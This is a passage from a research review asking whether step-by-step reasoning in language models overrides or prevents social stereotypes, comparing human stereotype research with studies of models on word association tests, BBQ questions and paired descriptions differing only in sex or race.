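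Other evidence on the situational account is also mixed. Elder and colleagues found that estimates of activation varied within one session even when the test measured them well, so measurement error cannot easily explain all of the variation. But the participants' surroundings had not changed between tests. In the larger study by Lai and colleagues, where students were tested explained only about 1% of the variation in their scores, though campuses may be too similar for this to be a good test of the situational account.

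If the account is right, training individuals and sending them back to the same surroundings is unlikely to remove a stereotype. An employer who wanted to weaken the link between "old" and "slow with computers" might do better to have older staff teach the software courses. At first, this would prevent the stereotype from being activated rather than remove it, because Daniel could still have the association in memory and the stereotype might return if he moved to another firm. There would be good reason to think the stored association had weakened only if the stereotype stayed inactive there too, under conditions that usually evoke it.

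## What the human findings predict for a model that reasons

### Fixed weights rule out removal

Psychologists had to run experiments to find out whether training weakens a stereotype, because almost anything people do can alter their memory. When a language model writes reasoning text, its weights stay the same. Developers normally stop changing the weights before the public uses the model. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls this "train then deploy". So if a model answers the question about the 85-year-old at the book club fairly with reasoning but not without it, removal of the stereotype cannot explain the difference.

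The argument fails for some newer systems. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, distinguish ordinary computation, which usually leaves a system unchanged after it answers, from methods that make a lasting change to it. Feng and colleagues' method updates some of the weights during use. Other systems save notes in an external memory, which can affect later answers without changing the weights. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes methods that turn reasoning text, which is normally discarded, into lasting memories. In such a system, reasoning could in principle weaken or strengthen a stereotype.

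The argument also requires comparing the same model with and without reasoning. Some studies instead compare a model trained to reason, such as OpenAI's o3, with one that was not, such as GPT-4.1. These models have different weights, so one may have weaker associations even without reasoning.

A mathematical result seems at first to undermine the argument. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that adding text to a prompt has the same effect on the output as a small change to the weights. In a simplified layer with weights W, let a be the input without the extra text and a + d the input with it. The layer computes W(a + d). It would get the same result from a alone if its weights were W + ΔW, where

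ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

If a layer's weight W is 2, its input a is 3, and the reasoning text adds d = 1 to that input, the layer computes 2 × (3 + 1) = 8. Raising the weight to 2⅔ would give the same result from the original input of 3. Reasoning text could therefore have the same effect as a weight change that cancels the link between "old" and "forgetful". But the model never stores this change, which differs from one token position to the next and disappears with the text, so the association remains in the weights.

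### The reasoning text becomes part of the question

When a model answers after reasoning, its input is the question plus everything it has written. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that when a model writes "aha", the only change for the next step is one more token of input. They suggest treating reasoning text as an addition to the prompt, which the model has learned to write because it makes correct answers more likely.

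A model that reasons before answering doesn't fit either human category exactly. Daniel had a stereotyped thought and corrected it, but the model may never have computed a stereotyped answer. The stereotyped answer it gives with reasoning off comes from a separate run, and shows only what it would have answered without the reasoning text.

The model does not quite match Ruth either. Most language models process text in one direction, so the hidden states for the question cannot depend on later text. If "85-year-old" makes "forgetful" accessible while the model processes the question, this happens with or without reasoning, as long as the prompts are identical up to that point. But the stereotype might become active only when the model has to name somebody. By then, a model that reasons has also processed its reasoning, which could keep the stereotype inactive.

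For a model, prevention has to mean that the stereotype stays inactive both during the reasoning and when the model computes its answer. Override means that the stereotype becomes active at either stage, but the answer is still fair.

### Post-training in the place of motivation

To avoid stereotyping, people need either a motive to correct the stereotype or a long-standing goal that keeps it inactive. Post-training may give models something similar. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, suggest that reasoning brings answers closer to the values that developers emphasised in training. They propose that these values might guide the response from early on, which would resemble prevention, or that the model might start with the stereotyped response and suppress it before the final answer, which would resemble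 override. They scored only the final answers, so they could not tell which had occurred.

It is also unclear which human motive post-training resembles. If developers reward a model only for answers that look fair to a grader, the result may be more like fear of disapproval than a personal commitment to fairness. We would then expect fair answers mainly on prompts like those the graders used.

### Six predictions

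The table applies the human findings to a model whose answers are fairer with reasoning than without it.

| Test | Result that would support override | Result that would support prevention | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short at different points | Early answers are biased and later ones fair, with the stereotype active in between | Answers stop being biased without the stereotype becoming active | Partly; the return of bias alone does not |
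| Use tasks that do not look like tests of bias | Bias persists | Answers are fair whenever the group appears | Partly |
| Compare items that fit the stereotype with items that contradict it | Reasoning is longer on counterstereotypic items | Reasoning is equally long on both | No |
| Compare socially regulated topics with others | Only regulated topics improve | Only regulated topics improve | No |
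| Ask related questions afterwards | Later answers are more stereotyped than usual | Later answers are no more stereotyped than usual | Only if rebound occurs |
| Alter stereotype information inside the model after it has reasoned | Strengthening or weakening it changes the decision | There is no active stereotype to alter | Best of the six |

Cutting a model's reasoning short resembles the deadlines in the weapon task, but the result is harder to interpret. If the model becomes biased again without its reasoning text, the text reduced the bias, but it could have done so either by correcting the stereotype or by keeping it inactive. A model may also answer some questions correctly without any reasoning text. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), ChatGPT models solved most of the trick questions they were given, which tempt people into a quick wrong answer, even when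 told to give the shortest possible answer without explanation.

Disguised tasks test whether fairness depends on recognising that a stereotype might be involved. Daniel must notice that a stereotype might be affecting him, whereas the committed men in Konstanz showed no stereotype activation in a reading task that seemed unrelated. *BiAxisBias* (2026) gives an example of how much a question's format can matter. Asked which of two drivers the police had stopped, with no evidence either way, Llama 3 70B refused to choose because the scenario might involve racial profiling. When it had to complete a similar item with "WHITE" or "BLACK", it chose "BLACK" and called this a neutral physical reference. A single forced choice could easily be chance, and the example does not compare answers with and without reasoning. Even a reliable difference between formats would leave some doubt about whether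 fairness depends on recognition, since a habit of preventing stereotype activation might also start only in familiar kinds of task.

Longer reasoning on items that contradict a stereotype would be weak evidence that the model is overriding the stereotype. People slow down when two pieces of information conflict, even if one is irrelevant, and a model might write more just because the item is unusual. Token counts therefore need supporting evidence from the content of the reasoning.

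If a model reasons more fairly about race than about flowers and insects, it could be either overriding stereotypes or preventing their activation. Apsel and Jones found that reasoning lowered scores for social stereotypes in some models but not for non-social associations. This may look like override limited to the topics developers trained the model on, but prevention can be just as selective. In another of their studies, with 46 men, Moskowitz and colleagues compared men committed to treating women as equals with men who were not. The two groups scored almost the same on a questionnaire about sexist attitudes (87.1 and 86.5, on a scale from 22 to 154) and did not differ reliably in how much they enjoyed thinking. The committed men were set apart by a goal concerning women, not by low prejudice or careful thinking in general. *The proactive control of stereotype activation*, which reports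 two experiments on stereotypes of African Americans, also describes such goals as inhibiting stereotypes rather than reacting to them once they are active.

Rebound would be more informative, because people show it after trying to suppress a thought. A model with fixed weights could show rebound only through text that remains in the conversation. If the system deletes the reasoning before the next question, that text can no longer affect the model's answers. A lack of rebound would not rule out override, since Daniel corrected his judgement without trying to suppress the thought.

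Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested nine open models for rebound. A typical prompt introduced a trip to Paris, told the model not to mention "Eiffel" and continued with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. The forbidden word generally became more likely, though GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no such effect. The baseline was the same kind of prompt with the longest stretches of other text, so the increase could come from having just read the word rather than from the prohibition. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) also tested prompts that mentioned a concept without forbidding it. A forbidden concept was much easier to detect in the models' hidden states than one that had not appeared, but harder to detect than one mentioned without a prohibition, which falls short of the rebound seen in people.

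The best way to test whether reasoning removes a stereotype or only overrides it is to alter the stereotype information inside the model after it has reasoned, and check whether the decision changes. Detecting the applicant's age there is not enough, because a model can represent "63 years old" without activating "slow with computers." Adding a strong stereotype from outside could bias even a model that had prevented the stereotype from activating, whereas doubling the existing signal has no effect if that signal is zero.

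### When thinking makes people and models worse

All six predictions assume that reasoning gives a model the chance to apply what it has learned about fairness. Reasoning might instead disrupt the use of learned associations in general. This idea comes from research on *chain-of-thought* prompting, in which a user tells a model to reason step by step before it answers. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for tasks on which this makes models worse. They expected to find them where verbal thinking makes people perform worse and the reason also applies to models. They tested six tasks on which verbal thinking was known to make people perform worse, and thought the reason also applied to models in three of them.

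| Task | Why thinking harms people | Does the reason apply to models? | Effect of reasoning on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a string of letters fits a hidden pattern | The pattern is hard to put into words | Yes | GPT-4o fell from 87.5% to 64.4% correct |
| Recognise a face | Words describe faces poorly | Yes | GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2% |
| Learn labels that include exceptions to a rule | Explaining favours simple rules | Yes | GPT-4o needed 12.5 passes through the list, up from 2.9 |
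| Spot a contradiction | Explaining how both statements could be true hides it | No | Mixed; GPT-4o rose from about 52% to 94% on two of three datasets |
| Judge how full a cup must be for its water to reach the rim at the same tilt as another cup's | Imagining the movement works better | No | No significant change |
| Choose the best of four flats | There is too much to remember | No | Mostly better, but Llama 3.1 70B often gave no answer |

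The largest drop that Liu and colleagues report, 36.3 percentage points on the letter strings, comes from comparing two different models, o1-preview and GPT-4o. The 23.1-point drop within GPT-4o is better evidence that reasoning hurt performance. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better with reasoning on the same task. The published version (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the results on the last three tasks as mixed.

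These models are now old, but studies of newer ones also find that reasoning has uneven effects. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended thinking helped with questions about what people mean in social situations but hurt on some others, where the first answer was sometimes right. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning was associated with failure on questions about what other people believe.

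Apsel and Jones drew a prediction about stereotypes from the letter strings. People learn the patterns in these strings by picking up which letters tend to occur together, without being able to state a rule. They may learn stereotypes in much the same way, from how often groups and traits appear together. If verbal reasoning interferes with this kind of knowledge in models, it should weaken all learned associations alike, including harmless ones. For example, "cause" is a neutral word that often appears near unpleasant ones such as "damage" and "illness", so reasoning should weaken its link to unpleasant things as well as the link between "old" and "forgetful".

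Their finding that non-social associations did not weaken counts against this prediction. Extending the result from letter strings to stereotypes was uncertain anyway. In the task by Liu and colleagues, the model had to find the pattern in 15 examples in the prompt, whereas a stereotype is already in its weights. Reasoning could interfere with finding a new pattern without affecting a stereotype the model has already learned.

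### The case against the analogy

Kambhampati and colleagues object to treating reasoning text as a record of thought. In one experiment, they trained some models to solve mazes by writing out the steps of a search before giving a path. They trained others on steps that belonged to different mazes, and these models solved new mazes about as well or better. The steps evidently did not have to make sense to improve the answer. A model might likewise write "wait, that would be a stereotype" because such phrases often precede answers that developers reward, whether or not a stereotype was active.

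They also deny that the length of the text measures effort. A model trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long searches when there were no walls between the start and the goal. Some training methods reward long text whether or not it helps. If they are right, a longer response to a counterstereotypic item is not equivalent to Daniel pausing to reread an application.

Another problem is that people fail to override stereotypes for reasons specific to humans. Daniel has limited attention, and forty applications would use up most of it. A model can still draw on all forty if they fit in its input, much as the models choosing a flat could consult every detail that people had to remember. Cutting off a model's reasoning removes text it would have used, which differs from dividing its attention. Even where people and models behave alike, the causes may differ. Russin, Pavlick and Frank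 (2025) found that similar meanings interfered with word analogies in both, but say it is unclear whether thinking step by step helps both for similar reasons.

These objections rule out inferring override from a model's phrasing or the length of its text. But the maze models were trained on a narrow task, so their results do not show that the content of reasoning never matters in a large language model. Kambhampati and colleagues exempt research into how the text helps the model from their criticism. Liu and colleagues use human findings only to choose what to test, and do not claim that models work like people. Researchers can still use the analogy in this way to choose experiments on hidden states. Such experiments can check whether a stereotype affects the answer without assuming that the model has anything like Daniel's thoughts.

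## Tests of model answers with reasoning switched on and off

The companies behind the best-known models keep the weights private, so outside researchers usually cannot examine the models' hidden states. They can still ask a model the same questions with reasoning switched on and off. Comparing the answers can show whether reasoning makes them fairer, but not whether it prevents stereotypes from arising or overrides them.

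### A word association test for models

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 ambiguous questions from BBQ, and it answered 98% correctly. They suspected that a less obvious test would bring out stereotypes, so they adapted the IAT. A model has no key presses to time, so their *LLM Word Association Test* measures its choices instead. The prompt contains two names, such as "Ben" and "Julia", and a shuffled list of words, half about careers and half about family. The model must write one of the two names after each word.

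Researchers calculate the score by adding the share of career words given to Ben to the share of family words given to Julia, then subtracting 1. A score of 1 means that every pairing fits the stereotype, −1 means that every pairing contradicts it, and 0 means no overall lean. In another version of the test, GPT-4 divided seven sciences and seven humanities subjects between "boy" and "girl". It gave "boy" five of the sciences and "girl" five of the humanities, so its score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

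Bai and colleagues found that answers across eight models leaned in the stereotypical direction for 19 of 21 stereotypes. The lean was strongest for race. When GPT-4 divided eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words between "white" and "black", it gave every pleasant word to "white" and every unpleasant one to "black".

They also tested GPT-4's decisions by having it write short profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple, and then recommend which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. To link the two tests, they had GPT-4 do both in response to a single prompt. When the association score was one point higher, the odds of a discriminatory decision were 2.68 times as high. So if half of the decisions that followed a balanced word list were discriminatory, about 73% of those that followed a fully stereotypical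 list would be.

This link is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4 had its own word pairings in its context when it made the decision and may have continued the pattern. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the decisions they posed closely mirrored the word lists. GPT-4 was less biased when it was asked about one person at a time. For example, it answered yes 91% of the time when asked whether a female student should study science.

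It is also uncertain how well the score reflects stored associations. Bai and colleagues compared it with a measure based on *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. They had no access to GPT-4's embeddings, so they used those of other OpenAI models. The two measures correlated at .36 across individual prompts and .72 across stereotypes, which suggests that they overlap but are not interchangeable.

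In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) gave the test to 40 Dutch speakers, who matched words to names such as Mohamed and Thomas. Half the words came from standard Dutch and half from Straattaal, a street language that developed in cities with many migrants. The average score was 0.84, and in 100 of the 160 completed tests every pairing was stereotypical. Oldenhof and colleagues think people noticed the two kinds of word and applied a rule to the whole list. They conclude that the test mainly measures explicit attitudes, though indirectly.

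Unlike people taking an IAT, their participants had as much time as they wanted. They probably saw little wrong with linking a street language to migrants, and anyone who did object could easily have chosen a different rule. A model that reasons first may also choose a different rule, in which case we could learn little about the association from its lower score.

### Fifteen stereotypes in four families of models

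Apsel and Jones used the 15 stereotypes that had produced consistent bias in the earlier study. They ran each test 50 times with reasoning and 50 times without, in models from four companies.

| Model | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
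| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The scores for Claude and GPT fell by more than two thirds, while those for Gemini and Llama did not change reliably. The GPT figures may be slightly off, because the paper's scores for each stereotype average 0.590 and 0.192, but the drop is large either way.

The averages hide big differences between stereotypes. The next table covers the two models that Apsel and Jones could switch between the two modes.

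| Association tested | Claude without | Claude with | Gemini without | Gemini with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people and guilt | 0.978 | 0.160 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Men and careers, women and family | 0.995 | 0.028 | 0.813 | 0.691 |
| Men and power | 0.703 | −0.247 | 0.688 | 0.676 |
| Black people and unpleasant words | 0.998 | 0.658 | 0.888 | 0.998 |
| Dark skin and unpleasant words | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.978 | 0.998 |
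| Old age and unpleasant words | 0.904 | 0.887 | 0.868 | 0.104 |
| Fatness and unpleasant words | −0.131 | −0.719 | −0.394 | −0.327 |

Six of the 15 tests measure stereotypes in the strict sense, meaning beliefs about what a group is like, such as that men are powerful or that mentally ill people are dangerous. The other nine pair a group, or in one case a kind of food, with good or bad words, so they measure something closer to prejudice. Reasoning had a larger effect on the stereotype tests. With reasoning switched on, Claude's average fell from 0.705 to 0.039 on those six tests and from 0.511 to 0.276 on the other nine. The pattern was the same for GPT.

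Apsel and Jones suggest that results on the skin-tone test did not improve because its words, "dark" and "light", have ordinary uses that have nothing to do with people. A writer may well call a tragedy dark. By contrast, almost anyone would recognise the link between Black people and guilt as a harmful stereotype. If this explanation is right, reasoning helps most when a task is easy to recognise as a test of bias. Results on these word lists would then be a poor guide to how a model treats the 63-year-old applicant, whose age is one detail in a file about accounting software.

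The second experiment by Apsel and Jones tested non-social associations with eight neutral words. Four, such as "cause", tend to appear near negative words, and four, such as "restore", tend to appear near positive ones. When asked directly, the models rated the two groups about equally pleasant. But when they had to divide words such as "joy" and "greed" between "restore" and "cause", they usually paired "joy" with "restore". Reasoning did not reduce this tendency in any of the four model families, and in GPT and Claude the score rose slightly, though not significantly.

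This fits their suggestion that reasoning brings in values from post-training, either early on or just before the final answer, since developers have no reason to train a model to stop linking "cause" with "greed". But the evidence that the effect is limited to social stereotypes is thin, because it rests on a single set of non-social words. Five of the 15 social tests also showed no significant fall when Apsel and Jones combined the four families, so a general effect could easily have failed to show up in the one non-social test too.

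### Other ways to get a lower score

Only half of these comparisons isolate the effect of reasoning. GPT-4.1 and o3 have different weights, and Llama may not have reasoned. Apsel and Jones instructed it to think step by step but also not to include any additional text in its response. Its scores in the two conditions never differed by more than 0.043 on any stereotype, as one would expect if the step-by-step instruction had no effect. In the other two comparisons, Claude's score fell sharply and Gemini's barely changed. Apsel and Jones did not analyse the reasoning text, so it is unclear how much Gemini reasoned.

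Claude's weights were the same in both conditions, which rules out the possibility that reasoning removed a stereotype from them. But several kinds of answer would score near zero and so look fair. A model without an active stereotype might assign the words more or less at random. A model that recognises the purpose of the list might deliberately give each name half of the career words and half of the family words. It could even give all 14 words to Ben, which scores 7/7 + 0/7 − 1, or zero.

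Claude's scores below zero weakly suggest that it overcorrected for a bias. If reasoning had merely kept the link between men and power inactive, the score should have dropped from 0.703 to about zero. Instead it dropped to −0.247, which means that Claude gave the powerful words more often to women. This evidence is not conclusive, because Apsel and Jones compared the score with the one obtained without reasoning and did not test whether it differed from zero. The test also has only four words in each category.

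### Reasoning and training on BBQ

A model cannot do well on BBQ just by balancing its answers. If, on ambiguous questions, it names the 85-year-old half the time and the 22-year-old the other half, its bias score is zero but so is its accuracy, and researchers report both.

*Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* compares ordinary chat models with models of the same family and size that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to reason. The researchers told both sets of models to reason before answering, so the difference between them reflects training, not whether reasoning was on. In a separate experiment, they made two of the reasoning-trained models skip reasoning by inserting a sentence stating that the reasoning was already finished.

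The table gives results for ambiguous questions. The last column, estimated from the other two, shows how often the model chose the stereotyped person when it named anyone.

| Model | Named somebody | Bias score | Stereotyped choices among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, ordinary | 7.1% | 3.4 | about 74% |
| Qwen 7B, trained to reason | 15.7% | 6.6 | about 71% |
| Same model, reasoning skipped | 73.9% | 13.1 | about 59% |
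| Llama 8B, ordinary | 20.0% | 7.1 | about 68% |
| Llama 8B, trained to reason | 21.1% | 7.9 | about 69% |
| Same model, reasoning skipped | 36.4% | 9.2 | about 63% |
| Qwen 32B, ordinary | 1.3% | 1.0 | about 88% |
| Qwen 32B, trained to reason | 8.3% | 5.2 | about 81% |

The reasoning-trained models had higher bias scores in all three pairs, which agrees with an earlier comparison by Wu and colleagues (2025). The difference was largest in Qwen 32B, where the reasoning-trained version scored 5.2 and the ordinary version 1.0. The reasoning-trained version named somebody six times as often, but the last column shows that it did not favour the stereotype more strongly when it did so. On disambiguated questions, where naming somebody is correct, it was more accurate than the ordinary version (95.4% compared with 89.7%) and had a lower bias score (1.2 compared with 3.7). Training to reason seems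 to have made the model more likely to commit to an answer. The researchers warn that the models also differ in their training data and alignment, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

Skipping the reasoning keeps the model's weights the same. In this comparison, reasoning cut the Qwen 7B model's bias score from 13.1 to 6.6 by greatly reducing how often the model named somebody without evidence. Of the answers that still named somebody, about 71% were stereotyped, compared with 59% without reasoning. Axt and Lai found a similar pattern in people, whose accuracy improved with a delay while their bias did not reliably change. In the models, reasoning may have removed many near-random guesses and left the questions on which the stereotype was strongest.

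These tests may also exaggerate the benefit of reasoning. The models had learned to reason before every answer, and skipping that step made them perform worse in general. In the Llama model, accuracy on disambiguated questions, where the passage contains the answer, fell from 90.5% to 62.9%. Part of the improvement with reasoning could come from reading the passage properly rather than from handling stereotypes differently.

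The researchers then looked at what went wrong in the reasoning. One question describes a grandfather and granddaughter trying to book a taxi with an app, and asks who was not comfortable using the phone. The Llama model's reasoning began with the correct observation that the passage did not contain this information. It then added assumptions about age and technology, and the model's final answer was the grandfather. The fair answer came first and further reasoning replaced it, which is the reverse of what Daniel did.

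Three people read the reasoning behind 300 wrong answers. They found that a stereotype was the main justification in 85% of cases and that 74% contained invented or irrelevant details. Agreement between the readers was moderate. They did not read the reasoning behind any right answers, so the figures do not show how much more common these patterns are in wrong ones.

Answers were less accurate and more biased when the reasoning text contained three or more words that mark a change of direction, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", so these words were not a reliable sign of successful correction. The total length of the text correlated only weakly with accuracy (−.16 on ambiguous questions and −.23 on disambiguated ones). Hard questions may well produce both more hesitation and more errors, so hesitation may not cause the errors.

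Describing the two patterns to the model and asking it to check its own reasoning for them worked better. On ambiguous questions, the Qwen 7B model's bias score fell from 6.6 to 3.3 and its accuracy rose from 84.3% to 91.0%. Accuracy on disambiguated questions dropped by about two percentage points, so some of the gain probably came from the model answering "unknown" more readily.

### Step-by-step prompts that mention bias

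Other researchers have no switch to use, so they prompt the model to reason. Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) found in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* that such prompts had mixed effects across five models and four sets of questions about gender.

Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, studied a stereotype that nobody mentions openly. They wrote 15 sentences in both Standard American English and African American English, so that "I'm just trying to get by" became "I'm just tryna get by". Three models judged the writer in eight ways, for example by choosing adjectives, suggesting a job or deciding whether to trust them. Another model rated the bias in each response from 1 to 10. The table shows how much higher the average bias rating was for responses about the African American English sentences.

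| Instructions | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.2 | Phi-4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.03 | 1.19 | 0.25 |
| Ignore dialect and stereotypes | 0.67 | 1.47 | 0.29 |
| Think step by step and check for dialect bias | 0.68 | 1.95 | 0.30 |
| Draft, criticise and revise | 0.38 | 0.51 | −0.04 |

Step-by-step prompting reduced the gap between the two dialects by two thirds in Claude and widened it in Llama. In Llama's answers without instructions, 11 of the 15 writers of Standard American English were trusted with an important task, compared with 7 of the 15 writers of African American English. With the step-by-step prompt, the counts were 14 and 2.

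However, the prompt also told the model to check whether dialect had influenced its judgement. A plain instruction to ignore dialect, without step-by-step reasoning, reduced Claude's gap just as much (second row of the table), so the warning about dialect alone could account for the smaller gap. Claude also began to refuse some tasks, such as choosing adjectives or guessing a name. Refusing may be the best response to such a request, but it doesn't show what Claude would have chosen.

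The same warning may have made Llama's answers worse by drawing attention to dialect, much as mentioning race increased automatic bias in the experiment by Payne, Lambert and Jacoby. But the study is small and the ratings vary widely. Claude's improvement is probably not due to chance, but the widening of Llama's average gap might be. A language model also produced the ratings, and it may share some of the stereotypes it is supposed to detect.

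In the procedure in the last row of the table, the model drafts an answer, is asked to find unsupported assumptions in it, and then revises it. This produced the smallest gap in all three models. It resembles override more closely than ordinary reasoning does, because any stereotyped answer appears in the draft before the correction begins.

### Does more reasoning help more?

If reasoning corrects biased first answers, more reasoning should leave less bias. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this prediction on cognitive biases such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. These biases are general errors of judgement that do not involve social groups, so the results apply to stereotypes only by analogy.

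Kraishan gave seven models 30 short business scenarios covering six such biases. Each scenario had a neutral version and a version with a feature that should make no difference. Kraishan measured bias by how far the answer shifted between the two, on a scale from 0 to 1. In GPT-5.1, the average shift was 0.243 with reasoning off and 0.299 with it on, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no reliable change either. These two comparisons isolate the effect of reasoning best, because the weights stayed the same. In the other two families, Kraishan compared reasoning models with separate non-reasoning ones and again found no reduction in bias.

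Raising the limit on reasoning did not help, partly because the models often did not reason for longer. Kraishan set limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, and Claude used an average of 437, 575 and 620. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every limit, and two other models often exceeded the lowest limit. Researchers who report only the limit may therefore be comparing similar amounts of reasoning. Studies that find no effect of more reasoning, including this one, show little about lengths that the models never reached.

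An instruction to restate every number in the scenario before answering slightly reduced anchoring in all five scenarios that tested for it. With so few scenarios, the effect just missed statistical significance. Kraishan considers the instruction worth testing further because it adds only one line to the prompt.

None of these studies tested a model released in 2026. The newest models they tested include GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both from late 2025. Apsel and Jones used models from 2024 and 2025, and the BBQ results come from small and medium-sized open models of the same period. Developers also run their own bias tests on new models. Anthropic's system cards include sections on BBQ, and OpenAI lists an evaluation called "First Person Fairness" in its card for GPT-5.5. These scores are useful for this report's question only if the developer tested the same model with reasoning on and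 off.

### The same person with one detail changed

*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (Pan, Daly and colleagues, 2026) used tasks closer to real decisions about people's lives than word lists or book club questions. Models read descriptions of real people from three datasets and predicted whether each person earned over $50,000, would reoffend or would default on a credit card. They also read a copy of each description with only the person's sex or race changed. A model that ignores this detail should give the same answer for both versions. The researchers tested three open models of about 32 billion weights, QwQ, Qwen3 and a DeepSeek model, and switched reasoning off by inserting an empty reasoning section.

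| | Same answer with reasoning | Different answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same answer without reasoning** | 37,208 pairs | 3,508 pairs |
| **Different answers without reasoning** | 620 pairs | 68 pairs |

Reasoning removed 620 differences between paired answers and created 3,508. The proportion of pairs with different answers rose from 1.7% to 8.6%, with increases in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The models also became far more confident. Among the pairs whose answers differed only with reasoning, the average gap between the two versions in the probability of answering "yes" was 0.024 without reasoning and 0.835 with it.

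This result is serious for anyone who gets a different decision because of their sex or race, but it is weaker evidence of stereotyping. If a stereotype caused the new differences, most of them should favour the same group and so widen the overall gap between groups. That gap grew in four of the nine combinations, shrank in four and stayed about the same in one, and it never changed by more than 3.5 percentage points. Many of the differences must therefore have cancelled out, with a man favoured in one pair and a woman in another.

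Changing one word in a description can change a model's reasoning, which may change its answer even if the word has nothing to do with a stereotype. Pan and colleagues made the models always choose the most likely next token, so random variation between runs cannot explain the differences, but sensitivity to trivial changes in wording still could. Testing this would require measuring how often the answer changes when the altered detail is irrelevant and carries no stereotype, such as the day of the week on which the person applied. In at least some cases the models did reason from sex, as when Qwen3 used gender-biased reasoning to reach different income predictions for a man and a woman.

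Pan and colleagues also cut the reasoning off at ten points and made the model answer immediately. On average, the gap between its answers for the two versions of a person grew as it reasoned for longer. If the models were overriding a stereotype, the gap should have started large and then narrowed. Something like that may have happened in the 620 pairs where reasoning removed a difference, but in nearly six times as many pairs, the two versions got the same answer at first and reasoning made the answers differ.

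## What the reasoning text reveals

Apsel and Jones scored only final answers, so they could not tell whether a model had suppressed a stereotype or never activated one. Researchers might be able to tell from the text that a model writes before its answer. Psychologists have no such record of what Daniel thought before he typed his 8. But the model's text helps only if it includes whatever led to the answer, and it often does not.

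### Counting tokens instead of milliseconds

People taking an IAT slow down when the sorting rule goes against an association. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, looked for a similar delay in five reasoning models by counting the tokens in their reasoning text. Three of the ten tests were about gender stereotypes, such as the link between men and science. Four paired race or age with pleasant and unpleasant words, one was about mental and physical illness, and two did not involve people.

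Each prompt listed the words in the test, stated a sorting rule and gave the model one word to sort. In the paper's example, the rule was that men go with careers and women with family, and the word was "Steve". The model used 64 tokens of reasoning and answered "career". Under the opposite rule, it used 192 tokens and answered "family". Both answers follow the rule correctly, so only the length of the reasoning can show a bias. Lee and Lai used 20 wordings of the prompt, which took 12,920 calls to each of three models through an online service (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). They ran gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B themselves.

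The table gives the average number of tokens for five of the tests, first when the rule fitted the association and then when the rule went against it.

| Association | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen-3 8B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 64 → 126 | 196 → 259 | 106 → 194 | 238 → 441 | 232 → 253 |
| Men and careers, women and family | 70 → 99 | 177 → 209 | 94 → 108 | 175 → 181 | 280 → 213 |
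| Men and science, women and arts | 92 → 154 | 181 → 205 | 94 → 105 | 170 → 176 | 230 → 183 |
| White names pleasant, Black names unpleasant | 330 → 522 | 222 → 230 | 140 → 149 | 295 → 317 | 386 → 339 |
| Young people pleasant, old people unpleasant | 88 → 131 | 213 → 238 | 113 → 121 | 246 → 270 | 207 → 219 |

On average, o3-mini used 53% more tokens when the rule went against the association. The gap in the "Steve" example is larger than usual for that test, partly because OpenAI reports o3-mini's token counts only in multiples of 64. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B also mostly used more tokens when the rule went against the association, though the differences were often small for social groups. Claude used more tokens on race and gender when the rule fitted the stereotype.

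### An active stereotype, an odd instruction or a safety check

Lee and Lai interpret longer text as greater computational effort. A model does perform computation for every token it writes, but that doesn't explain why it writes more. An active stereotype might interfere with applying the rule. The extra text might also come from rechecking an unusual rule or from assessing whether the request is offensive.

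In the test with flowers and insects, all five models wrote more when they had to sort insects as pleasant, even though developers have no reason to train a model to be careful about insects. In DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B, the effect was larger than on any test about people. The pattern can therefore occur without a safety check, and a larger token gap does not mean a more harmful bias.

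The control cannot separate the effect of an active association from that of an odd instruction, because "insects are pleasant" contradicts a learned association and is also odd. A better control would be a rule that is odd without contradicting anything the model has learned, such as sorting men with triangles and women with squares. If the model used as many extra tokens on that rule as on sorting men with family, oddness alone would be enough to explain the result. Even then, "men go with family" can be odder for a model than the opposite only if the model has learned the usual pairing. The token gap is therefore reasonable evidence of a stored association, but poor evidence that the stereotype would become active in a task that did not mention men, women, careers and family in its first few lines.

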